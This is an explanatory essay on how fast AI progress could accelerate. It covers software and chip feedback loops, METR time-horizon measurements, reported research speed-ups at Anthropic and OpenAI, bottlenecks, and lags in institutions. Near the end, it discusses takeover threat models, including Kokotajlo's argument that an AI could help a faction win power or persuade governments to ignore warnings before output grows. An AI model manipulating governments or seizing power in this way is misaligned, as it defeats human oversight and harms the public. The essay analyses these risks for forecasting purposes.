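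AI could help build trust faster. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that people come to trust a cryptographic system after repeated attempts to break it fail. If AI can do in a month the testing that once took human researchers years, part of NIST's ten-year process could get shorter. Governments and companies would still have to agree on which standard to adopt.

Other steps take time because the people involved need it. The June executive order gives officials 180 days, until about 19 December 2026, to publish a proposed rule that would make government contractors adopt the new standards by the end of 2030. Under the usual American procedure, the public can then comment before the rule becomes final. AI could help a small contractor read the proposal and write a reply in an afternoon, so a shorter comment period might be fair, but a one-day period would defeat the purpose because many of those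 affected would not hear of the rule in time to object. Courts also have to hear both sides and allow appeals. Legislators have to vote, and voters can replace them only at elections.

New York had its law on burying wires in 1884, so even perfect AI drafting would have saved almost none of the five years of delay that followed. AI might have designed the conduits sooner, but the companies did not want to pay for them and had the right to go to court. Further delay became politically impossible only after a public death. Similarly, the hand-loom weavers had already put their case to Parliament, and a better-written bill would not have given them votes.

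People can, however, do some of the slow steps before they need the result. Vought's memorandum asks agencies for "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that an administrator can switch cryptographic methods by changing a settings file, without waiting for new software. A legislature could similarly decide in advance what a regulator may order in an emergency, for how long, and which court will review it. Debate and consent would then happen at their ordinary pace, leaving only the technical steps for the emergency. This works only if somebody has foreseen the danger at least roughly, as NIST did when it prepared for quantum computers.

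## Where the AI loop runs: in the laboratory or through the economy

A better steam engine could help engineers build the next one only after it had left the workshop. A foundry had to cast its parts, a mine owner had to buy it, and the engineers had to watch it pump before they learned much from it. Cars similarly needed refineries, roads and drivers. When customers or foundries were slow, the technology improved slowly too.

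An AI company that uses its models to write better training software depends on far fewer outsiders. It already has the computers and researchers, and it can put a new model to work on the next one as soon as training ends. If this is enough to keep progress accelerating, the third premise of the analogy is wrong for AI, because the loop can run without AI first spreading through the wider economy. The premise is at least partly right if the company soon needs better chips or more paying customers.

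### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and the methods for getting more out of a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and do all the work this requires, including mining the raw materials.

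All three loops increase what Forethought calls effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software quality. Halving the computation a program needs for the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | What it needs from outside the laboratory | Chance that it would accelerate alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
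| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | Electricity and chips already in place | About 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | Chip designers, equipment makers and factories | About 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Mines, construction, power and robots | About 80% | 100,000-fold |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 per cent for all three loops. These very rough estimates assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, and leave out obstacles such as regulation or war.

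The AI software loop depends least on the outside world, but it is also the least likely to accelerate on its own. Progress accelerates if doubling the research that goes into a technology more than doubles its level. For AI software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings for each doubling of intellectual work, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could easily fall above or below the threshold of one. For chips, each doubling of research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, the same ratio that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for Moore's law. Some of that research spending went on equipment, so intellectual work alone would achieve less. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design would add to that growth.

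New generations of software can be produced much faster than new generations of steam engines were. James Watt's first commercial engines and Richard Trevithick's Cornish engine were 36 years apart, long enough for 144 consecutive three-month training runs. Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays in all three loops, but still considers the remaining delays a reason to doubt that a takeoff would be extremely sudden.

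AI companies will probably automate software research first. They can record their own researchers at work and train models on the recordings, and a computer can often immediately check whether a change helped. Chip engineers work for other companies, learn much of their craft from older colleagues, and have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Factory work also needs robots, which have improved more slowly than other kinds of AI.

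Forethought describes several scenarios. In the "bumpy" one, AI software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and chips and factories drive a slower acceleration later. In the "gradual" one, neither software nor chip design can sustain acceleration, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as robots build more factories. The history of steam and oil is a much better guide to the gradual scenario than to the bumpy one, because each round of the gradual loop depends on mines, construction sites and power stations.

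### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do technical work is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by how long they take. It then tests an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

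A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. Success also varies by task, so the horizon does not mean that the model can do half of every two-hour job. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers start without background on the task, so METR compares them to new employees or contractors rather than to people who know the project well.

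METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is about threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

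The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others.

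Forecasters have still found it hard to keep up. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model before it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. The estimate for the new model was uncertain, however, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

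### How much faster the laboratories are moving

AI companies now report that models do much of their research. At OpenAI, agents produce more than three days of research output for every day that a human researcher works, according to Fortune (2026). *Research acceleration* (2026), a company post from September, announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also cautions that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress has probably not sped up as much as these measures of activity suggest.

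Jones's equation illustrates how large the difference could be. If agents add three days of work to each human day, total research effort quadruples. If λ, which allows for duplicated effort, is 0.5, progress is only twice as fast.

METR estimated a speed-up of about that size at another company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

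The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison misleading.

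METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the central estimate, AI would then have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the redacted material. The finding deserves more weight than a company's description of its own progress, but less than a result that other researchers can reproduce.

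### The 15 per cent threshold

Faster progress is not necessarily self-sustaining. A laboratory might double its pace when AI takes over half the work and then stay at that pace, or slow down again as improvements get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to speed up research for acceleration to sustain itself, measuring AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their September 2026 calibration, a one-point rise on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual effect at about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

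If these percentages compound, research productivity has to double with every five points on the index to meet the threshold, but at the observed rate it doubles about every eight. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun. They found ample evidence that the effect was growing, however, and do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

Both percentages are imprecise. The 15 per cent depends on a model of how hard improvements are to find, and the 9 per cent depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which can be wrong. The calculation also averages the effect of AI over a period in which that effect was rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than 9 per cent.

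METR's finding at Anthropic came two months later and makes the 9 per cent figure look low, though it doesn't show that anyone has crossed the threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains why by dividing the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger, but the evidence for the third is only a little stronger, because some recent progress came from new training methods that happened to work well. The greatest remaining doubt is about the second link, whether more labour can keep increasing total effort when computing power is scarce.

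### Experiments need scarce computing power

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, and that requires chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. If AI makes its researchers ten times as productive at writing code and reading results, it can still run only 100. Cunningham and colleagues add that better algorithms have historically depended on growing amounts of computing power, and that this growth could run into limits on electricity or capital.

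One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more informative ones. But some questions can be answered only by running the experiment, so a laboratory cannot keep improving its choices forever.

Davidson replies more directly, citing what happened at Anthropic, where progress roughly doubled even though the growth of computing power had not sped up. If scarce computing power strictly limited progress, extra labour would have made little difference. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, some of which he had seen economists endorse. It does not rule out a bottleneck that appears after one or two more doublings, which he always considered more plausible.

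Some algorithms may also help only in very large models. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not discover or use them, however clever they were. METR's conclusion that there is no obvious bottleneck over the next year counts against this. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers must take the conclusion largely on trust.

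A bottleneck in computing power would not stop AI from improving itself but would move the loop out of the laboratory. An AI company would need more or better chips, so progress would depend on the slower cycles of chip design and factory construction.

### Narrow gains and broad gains

AI companies can improve a model most easily on tasks where a computer can check its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts, which requires a quick way to identify them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

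Cunningham and colleagues show that narrow gains could have two different results. If AI becomes very good at AI research but not much better at other work, the loop inside the laboratory could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. If AI improves only at some parts of AI research, such as optimising code, the acceleration would be brief.

Gains within research have been uneven, according to OpenAI's figures from November 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

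Judgement seems to be another weak point. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to a researcher's actual work. Two research groups wrote down the main questions from their unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the results. AI agents then tried to answer the questions using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could not yet do this kind of research. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail, but the test includes the false starts and unclear results that most benchmarks leave out.

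The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the broadest version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with records from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the forecasts imply a length of about 27 hours for the best models of September 2026, but OpenAI's records suggest about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam compares the same models, the forecasts are still 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

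The 12-minute figure sounds short largely because it requires 80 per cent reliability. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50 per cent horizon is probably closer to two hours than to 12 minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time can help a researcher a lot if its failures are easy to spot. Otherwise the researcher has to check everything, and much of the saving disappears. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that models do worse on messy ones.

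This evidence is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour time horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for three days. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI is speeding up research, because an assistant can speed up research without being able to work alone. But it counts against assuming that the speed-up will continue smoothly until no people are left in the loop.

### Who pays for the chips

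AI laboratories also depend on the wider economy for the money to buy computing power. Some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen. At that rate, one researcher would use almost $6 million worth over 250 working days. A company can sustain this spending only if customers or investors pay for it.

Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback loop in their model because extra income from AI can pay for chips and data that relieve the bottlenecks in research. The loop therefore depends on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. If hospitals and factories take ten years to find profitable uses for AI, less of that income arrives in time to pay for the next generation of chips.

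Investors can provide money before the revenue arrives. A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic recently did, can spend income it expects to earn later. Governments could also provide early funding, as they did for nuclear power and jet aircraft during the Second World War. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research, though it loses some revenue. A laboratory still depends on the economy in the long run, because investors will stop paying if the profits they expect never arrive. But each of these methods lets the technology advance several years ahead of its diffusion, which is enough time for many software cycles of about three months each.

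How much the third premise matters therefore depends on the strength of the software loop. If each software improvement speeds up the next even with a fixed stock of chips, the company needs customers only to cover its running costs. If the loop is too weak for that, as the September calibration suggests it still was, lasting acceleration requires a growing supply of chips, which somebody outside the laboratory has to make and pay for.

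### From the laboratory to physical industry

Even a very fast takeoff in software would not immediately change factories, power stations or hospitals. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The baseline is the average pace at which human scientists and engineers have improved these technologies over the last 20 years. If AI could do all of their intellectual work from 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress at the old pace happen in each calendar year.

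Steam engines illustrate what the slow-motion analogy implies. Over 120 years, the coal that pumping engines burned per horsepower-hour fell from 44 pounds to 3. At ten years of progress per calendar year, the same improvement would take 12 years, and at a hundred, a little over 14 months.

Cotra describes three views of what would happen.

- **Fast takeoff.** AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology changes little. Then it takes only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology.
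- **Slow takeoff.** The loop accelerates only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. Physical technology starts to speed up before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
- **No takeoff.** AI makes research modestly faster, or merely prevents a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

This measure separates disagreement about when AI will match human researchers from disagreement about how fast physical technology will then improve, two questions that the word "takeoff" tends to blur. Someone can expect AI to match human researchers by 2028 and still expect physical technology to improve at roughly its usual pace. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold both views, and that this explains more of their disagreement with worried people than differences over when human-level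 AI will arrive.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects that almost nobody has studied the second step. It considers it quite plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts. But how long a technology takes to build also depends on how hard it is to build, which forecasts of nanotechnology within a year or two rarely estimate. More and better workers help only if a shortage of such workers was the main obstacle.

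Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. It knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and calculated that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

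Such estimates have sometimes worked well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that the failures might look much worse. These cases also show how long it can take to build something after someone has the idea. Tsiolkovsky had the right equation, but other people needed four decades to build the pumps, engines and tanks.

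Output statistics would not settle the question, because output could rise tenfold whether or not anyone had built a particular weapon or medicine. Examples from biology would not settle it either. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply very quickly, but flies can reproduce without chip factories. For most physical technologies, nobody has yet made even a rough estimate of how many years of progress AI could produce in one year.

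### Current views on takeoff speed

METR's November findings led many people in the field to expect AI research to be automated sooner. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes the researcher Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation from Anthropic's internal figures has AI leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

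The speed-up surprised some close observers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. His upper figure could still be nearly right, since the plausible range in METR's study runs from about 1.3 to 3. Forecasters who extend the curve must also assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does, and the evidence on judgement makes this doubtful.

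The new evidence moved Davidson strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks continued acceleration "could go either way", close to the 50 per cent chance that Forethought gave the software loop in 2025. Even without it, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he considers more than the world can handle. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has a similar worry about speed, and in September he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

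Christiano's 2018 argument for a slow takeoff fits part of this evidence, because AI has sped up research well before it could do all of the work itself. But he measures takeoff by world output, and faster research inside a few laboratories doesn't show how quickly world output will grow.

Sceptics doubt different parts of the argument. Naam thinks forecasters should use records of real work instead of extrapolating from benchmarks. Those records show AI completing much shorter tasks, and improving more slowly, than the forecasts predict. Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks and welcomed the move towards testing models on such tasks. Cotra describes an economic version of the sceptical view, in which human-level AI would keep growth in rich countries at about 2 per cent a year for a little longer, or raise it by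 perhaps half a percentage point.

Data from the next few years could narrow this range. If laboratories keep speeding up while their computing power grows at its usual rate, it will become harder to believe that experiments are the bottleneck. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of workplace records that OpenAI already publishes. Those records would show whether Anthropic's models are speeding up messy research or mainly the well-defined tasks that METR could measure.

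## What happens when only some things speed up

The fifth premise is that a fast takeoff differs only in speed, like a film played at ten times its normal rate, in which the scenes keep their order and their share of the running time. This requires a single number, s, such that anything that used to take T years would now take T/s. The same s would have to apply to inventing a technology, building a factory, passing a law, holding an election and raising a child.

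The order of events can change when s differs between processes. Suppose a company needs five years to develop a new kind of drone, and a legislature that starts at the same time needs three years to pass a law about it. The law arrives two years before the drone. If AI makes the development ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the legislature, the drone arrives after six months, two and a half years before the law.

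Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also argues that if every process sped up equally, "the trajectory of history wouldn't change". Speeding up technology alone has the same effect as slowing down everything else.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse first imagine everything speeding up equally, with the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

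The missile crisis shows how much some decisions depend on time for second thoughts. But Kennedy's remark makes a faster crisis alarming only if people still think at their usual speed. If events and thinking both sped up tenfold, the crisis would last 31 hours but feel like 13 days, and people would make the same decision.

Forethought therefore offers a second version, in which technology advances from 1925 to 2025 at its actual pace, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. This is closer to what a technological takeoff would be like. It leaves out the help people might get, since nobody in 1962 had an AI adviser to read the cables and compare the options. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions.

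Nuclear weapons illustrate how far technology could outpace diplomacy. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb seven years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. If weapons research alone had been ten times as fast, the hydrogen bomb would have arrived within nine months, but the treaty would still have taken 23 years. It would then have had to cover the equivalent of 230 years of weapons research at the old pace.

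### Seven centuries in five years

A 2026 essay, *the renaissance foom*, imagines a scholar living through the period from 1340 to 2020 compressed into five "years", each representing 136 real years. The essay credits the idea to a comment by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In December of the first year, Gutenberg prints his Bibles and goes bankrupt. Printed pamphlets help start the Reformation the following April. Railways arrive in June of the fourth year and the telegraph in July. In the fifth year, people reach the moon in July, and deep learning begins to beat humans at narrow tasks in December.

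The author calls the essay an "intuition pump" and takes no position on how an intelligence explosion would work. LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss takeoff, automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing. The essay shows how benefits and harms can arrive together. In it, people use printing presses to spread science and to organise massacres, and use mathematics to improve maps and to navigate slave ships. It isn't evidence about how fast a takeoff would be.

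The essay slows down only the scholar. Everyone else has an ordinary lifetime in which to learn a trade, argue about new ideas and train successors. When Darwin publishes *On the Origin of Species* in August of the fourth year, the scholar's children believe it, though the scholar doesn't. At 136 years per year, a child grows up in seven weeks of the scholar's time. In a real takeoff of that speed, the children would be barely older by October, and a new idea would spread only if adults who had grown up with the old ones accepted it.

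A longer version, *the renaissance foom and the double ouroboros*, also acknowledges that new capabilities in the compressed history always needed "a human hand on the lever", while AI might not. The essay therefore speeds up a process that ran at human speed because people did every step. A takeoff would be fast because those steps no longer needed people.

### What AI can hurry

Forethought expects the largest speed-ups in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. It expects smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

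*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collected speed-ups from 16 publications. The first three rows of the table come from that review, and the three-month experiment comes from a researcher surveyed for the paper.

| Process | Usual time | With AI or robots |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a Wikipedia-style science article | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes |
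| Finding which genes differ in activity between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes |
| Making a set of 20 chemical compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours |
| Measuring an effect three months after a treatment | 3 months | 3 months |
| Waiting for the next US presidential election | up to 4 years | up to 4 years |
| Raising a child to adulthood | 18 years | 18 years |

AI can speed up analysis, design and software the most, but speeding up a task doesn't shorten a project much if something else is holding the project up. The figures in the first two rows are rough because the human and AI times come from different sources.

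AI can only partly speed up building and testing. Forethought estimates that a power station or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, not counting permits, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Robots that work day and night could shorten this further, but somebody still has to make and deliver the equipment. In a medical trial, AI could find suitable patients sooner and analyse the results in minutes, but the patients' bodies would take just as long to respond.

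AI would hardly speed up some processes at all. For example, it takes decades to find out whether a treatment meant to slow ageing makes 50-year-olds live longer. AI could search old medical records for a blood measurement that predicts how long people live, which would give an early answer. But doctors would still have to wait to learn whether patients who improved on that measurement lived longer.

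People set the timing of elections and the length of notice periods. After Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of their COVID-19 vaccine trial, almost a month passed before the American regulator's advisers met to discuss emergency approval. Forethought suggests that one reason may have been a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster research doesn't shorten that notice period, though lawmakers could.

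### How slow steps come to dominate

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate the length of a research project with a simple formula:

total time = (time that AI can compress ÷ speed-up) + time that it cannot

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of waiting for biological processes. They assume that advanced AI makes the thinking and writing 100 times as fast and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project then takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The three months of waiting grow from 8 per cent of the project to 83 per cent, so even infinitely fast AI could save only another 0.6 months.

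Official procedures could limit the speed-up as much as biology does. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. If that doesn't change, their example project takes about five to eight months, and its speed-up falls from tenfold to between 4.5-fold and 7-fold. They also cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Most of that time is waiting, which journals could reduce.

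The eight senior researchers surveyed mostly thought the assumed speed-ups for designing and running experiments were too high. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample is small, and the researchers' expertise is in today's biology rather than future AI.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a more general argument using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how steps that must be done in sequence limit the speed of a whole task. If 10 per cent of scientific work is a chain of insights, each depending on the last, then science can become at most ten times as fast, however many AI workers do the rest. The paper notes that this matches an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and the limit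 holds only if each insight takes as long as before. Workers who think faster can reach each insight sooner, so the time cells take to grow is a firmer limit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade is still likely. They argue that the slowest fields don't set the overall pace, because progress in mathematics and simulation could make up for a standstill in medicine. Scientists could also use cheap AI labour to get more out of old data.

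In their version of Jones's research equation, research effort must grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. Their conservative forecast is that it will grow ten-millionfold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. Allowing for a fixed supply of laboratory workers and equipment raises the required growth, but it remains far below the forecast.

The argument is weaker if researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which this happens, based on a suggestion by Phil Trammell. In that model, ten million times as much research effort speeds up progress only about 13 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their conclusion is then no longer clear.

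Even if the estimate of the average speed-up is right, an uneven speed-up would bring only parts of the world of 2125 forward to the 2030s. Society might then have the mathematics of 2125, medicine only a few decades ahead of today's, and voters who went to school in the 2010s. No past society had such a combination, so a sped-up version of history is a poor guide to it.

### Measuring a lag in doublings

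Whether institutions keep up depends on how their lag compares with the technology's doubling time. If institutions take L years to adjust and the technology doubles every D years, the technology changes by a factor of 2^(L/D) before they adjust. Under a uniform speed-up, L and D shrink by the same factor, so 2^(L/D) stays the same.

The table compares the fall in the hours of work needed to buy light with the time American factories took to reorganise around electricity. It then compares METR's doubling times with possible lags for AI.

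| Technology | Doubling or halving time | Lag | Change during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 12.4 years | 40 years | 9-fold |
| AI, at the 2019–2025 rate | 7 months | 2 years | 11-fold |
| AI, at the November 2026 rate | 3.6 months | 2 years | 100-fold |
| AI, at the November 2026 rate | 3.6 months | 1 year | 10-fold |

A two-year lag is one-twentieth as long as a forty-year one, but at the latest rate, the change during it is about eleven times as large. To keep the change to ninefold, institutions would have to adjust in just under a year, about 41 times as fast as the factories did. The two-year rows also show that a society can fall further behind even if it adjusts as quickly as before. When the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the change over two years rose from 11-fold to 100-fold.

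The example shows only why the length of a lag means little without a doubling time to compare it with. These factors don't show that AI will be eleven times as disruptive as electric light, because the price of light and METR's time horizon measure different things. An AI that can complete tasks 100 times as long isn't necessarily 100 times as useful or dangerous.

The doubling time could also keep falling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that full automation of AI research could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if returns to research stayed at their estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared. At that speed, a two-year lag would span twenty years of progress at today's pace. The paper notes that there is no direct evidence on how far slow processes would limit this speedup.

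People can narrow the gap by slowing the technology or by adapting faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that political and social barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if it were technically possible.

### When decisive events come before growth

Economic growth may be one of the slower processes. Kokotajlo argues that this makes world output, which Christiano uses to define takeoff, a poor measure of it. Kokotajlo thinks the most important event is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI abilities could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may depend on different abilities and take different amounts of time. He thinks the loss would quite likely come first.

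An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, so it would hardly affect output. But a political faction might still pay for its advice and use it to win power. Speeding up the whole economy also requires new products, factories and robots, while seizing power might require only a few good decisions. If an AI could persuade governments to ignore the people warning about it, it would not have to seize power.

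Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical example. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, and by 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output did not clearly speed up until much later, around 1850 on his reading. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) cautions that he is not a historian, had not studied these cases in detail, and does not think they prove anything about AI.

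Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. He compared estimates of population, on which output figures for this period mostly rest.

| Population growth (per cent a year) | Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Even 0.14 per cent a year was fast by earlier standards, and Britain's growth nearly tripled after 1500. Christiano thought the modern equivalent of the conquests would be a world in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with events becoming clearly strange during the second doubling, and he would not find that surprising. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, but he still found a wider gap between growth and decisive events plausible.

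Christiano's objection works better for Britain than for Spain, which conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century while its own population grew hardly faster than before. There would have been little warning in Spain's growth, and the Aztecs, who had the most to lose, had no way to observe it.

Christiano also expects companies to develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies. Each version could then raise output for months or years before a much better one appears. This is plausible for software, but factories and offices reorganise slowly, which suggests that much of the gain would come later.

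Kokotajlo considers the share prices of AI companies a better, though still flawed, guide than world output because investors act on what they expect. Share prices could mislead because, as Forethought notes, very capable AI might raise interest rates as well as expected profits, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by its political circumstances, such as whether small failures give a warning before large ones, how many groups control advanced AI, and how seriously people take the risks.

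## Which past events are the right comparison

Forecasting AI from history requires deciding which past events AI resembles, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. An insurer faces it with a smoker who runs marathons, because smokers and marathon runners die at different rates and neither rate shows which group is the better comparison. AI could be compared with steam and electricity, with inventions that did little until they crossed a threshold, or with the rise of human intelligence, and each choice leads to a different forecast.

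### Three classes, three forecasts

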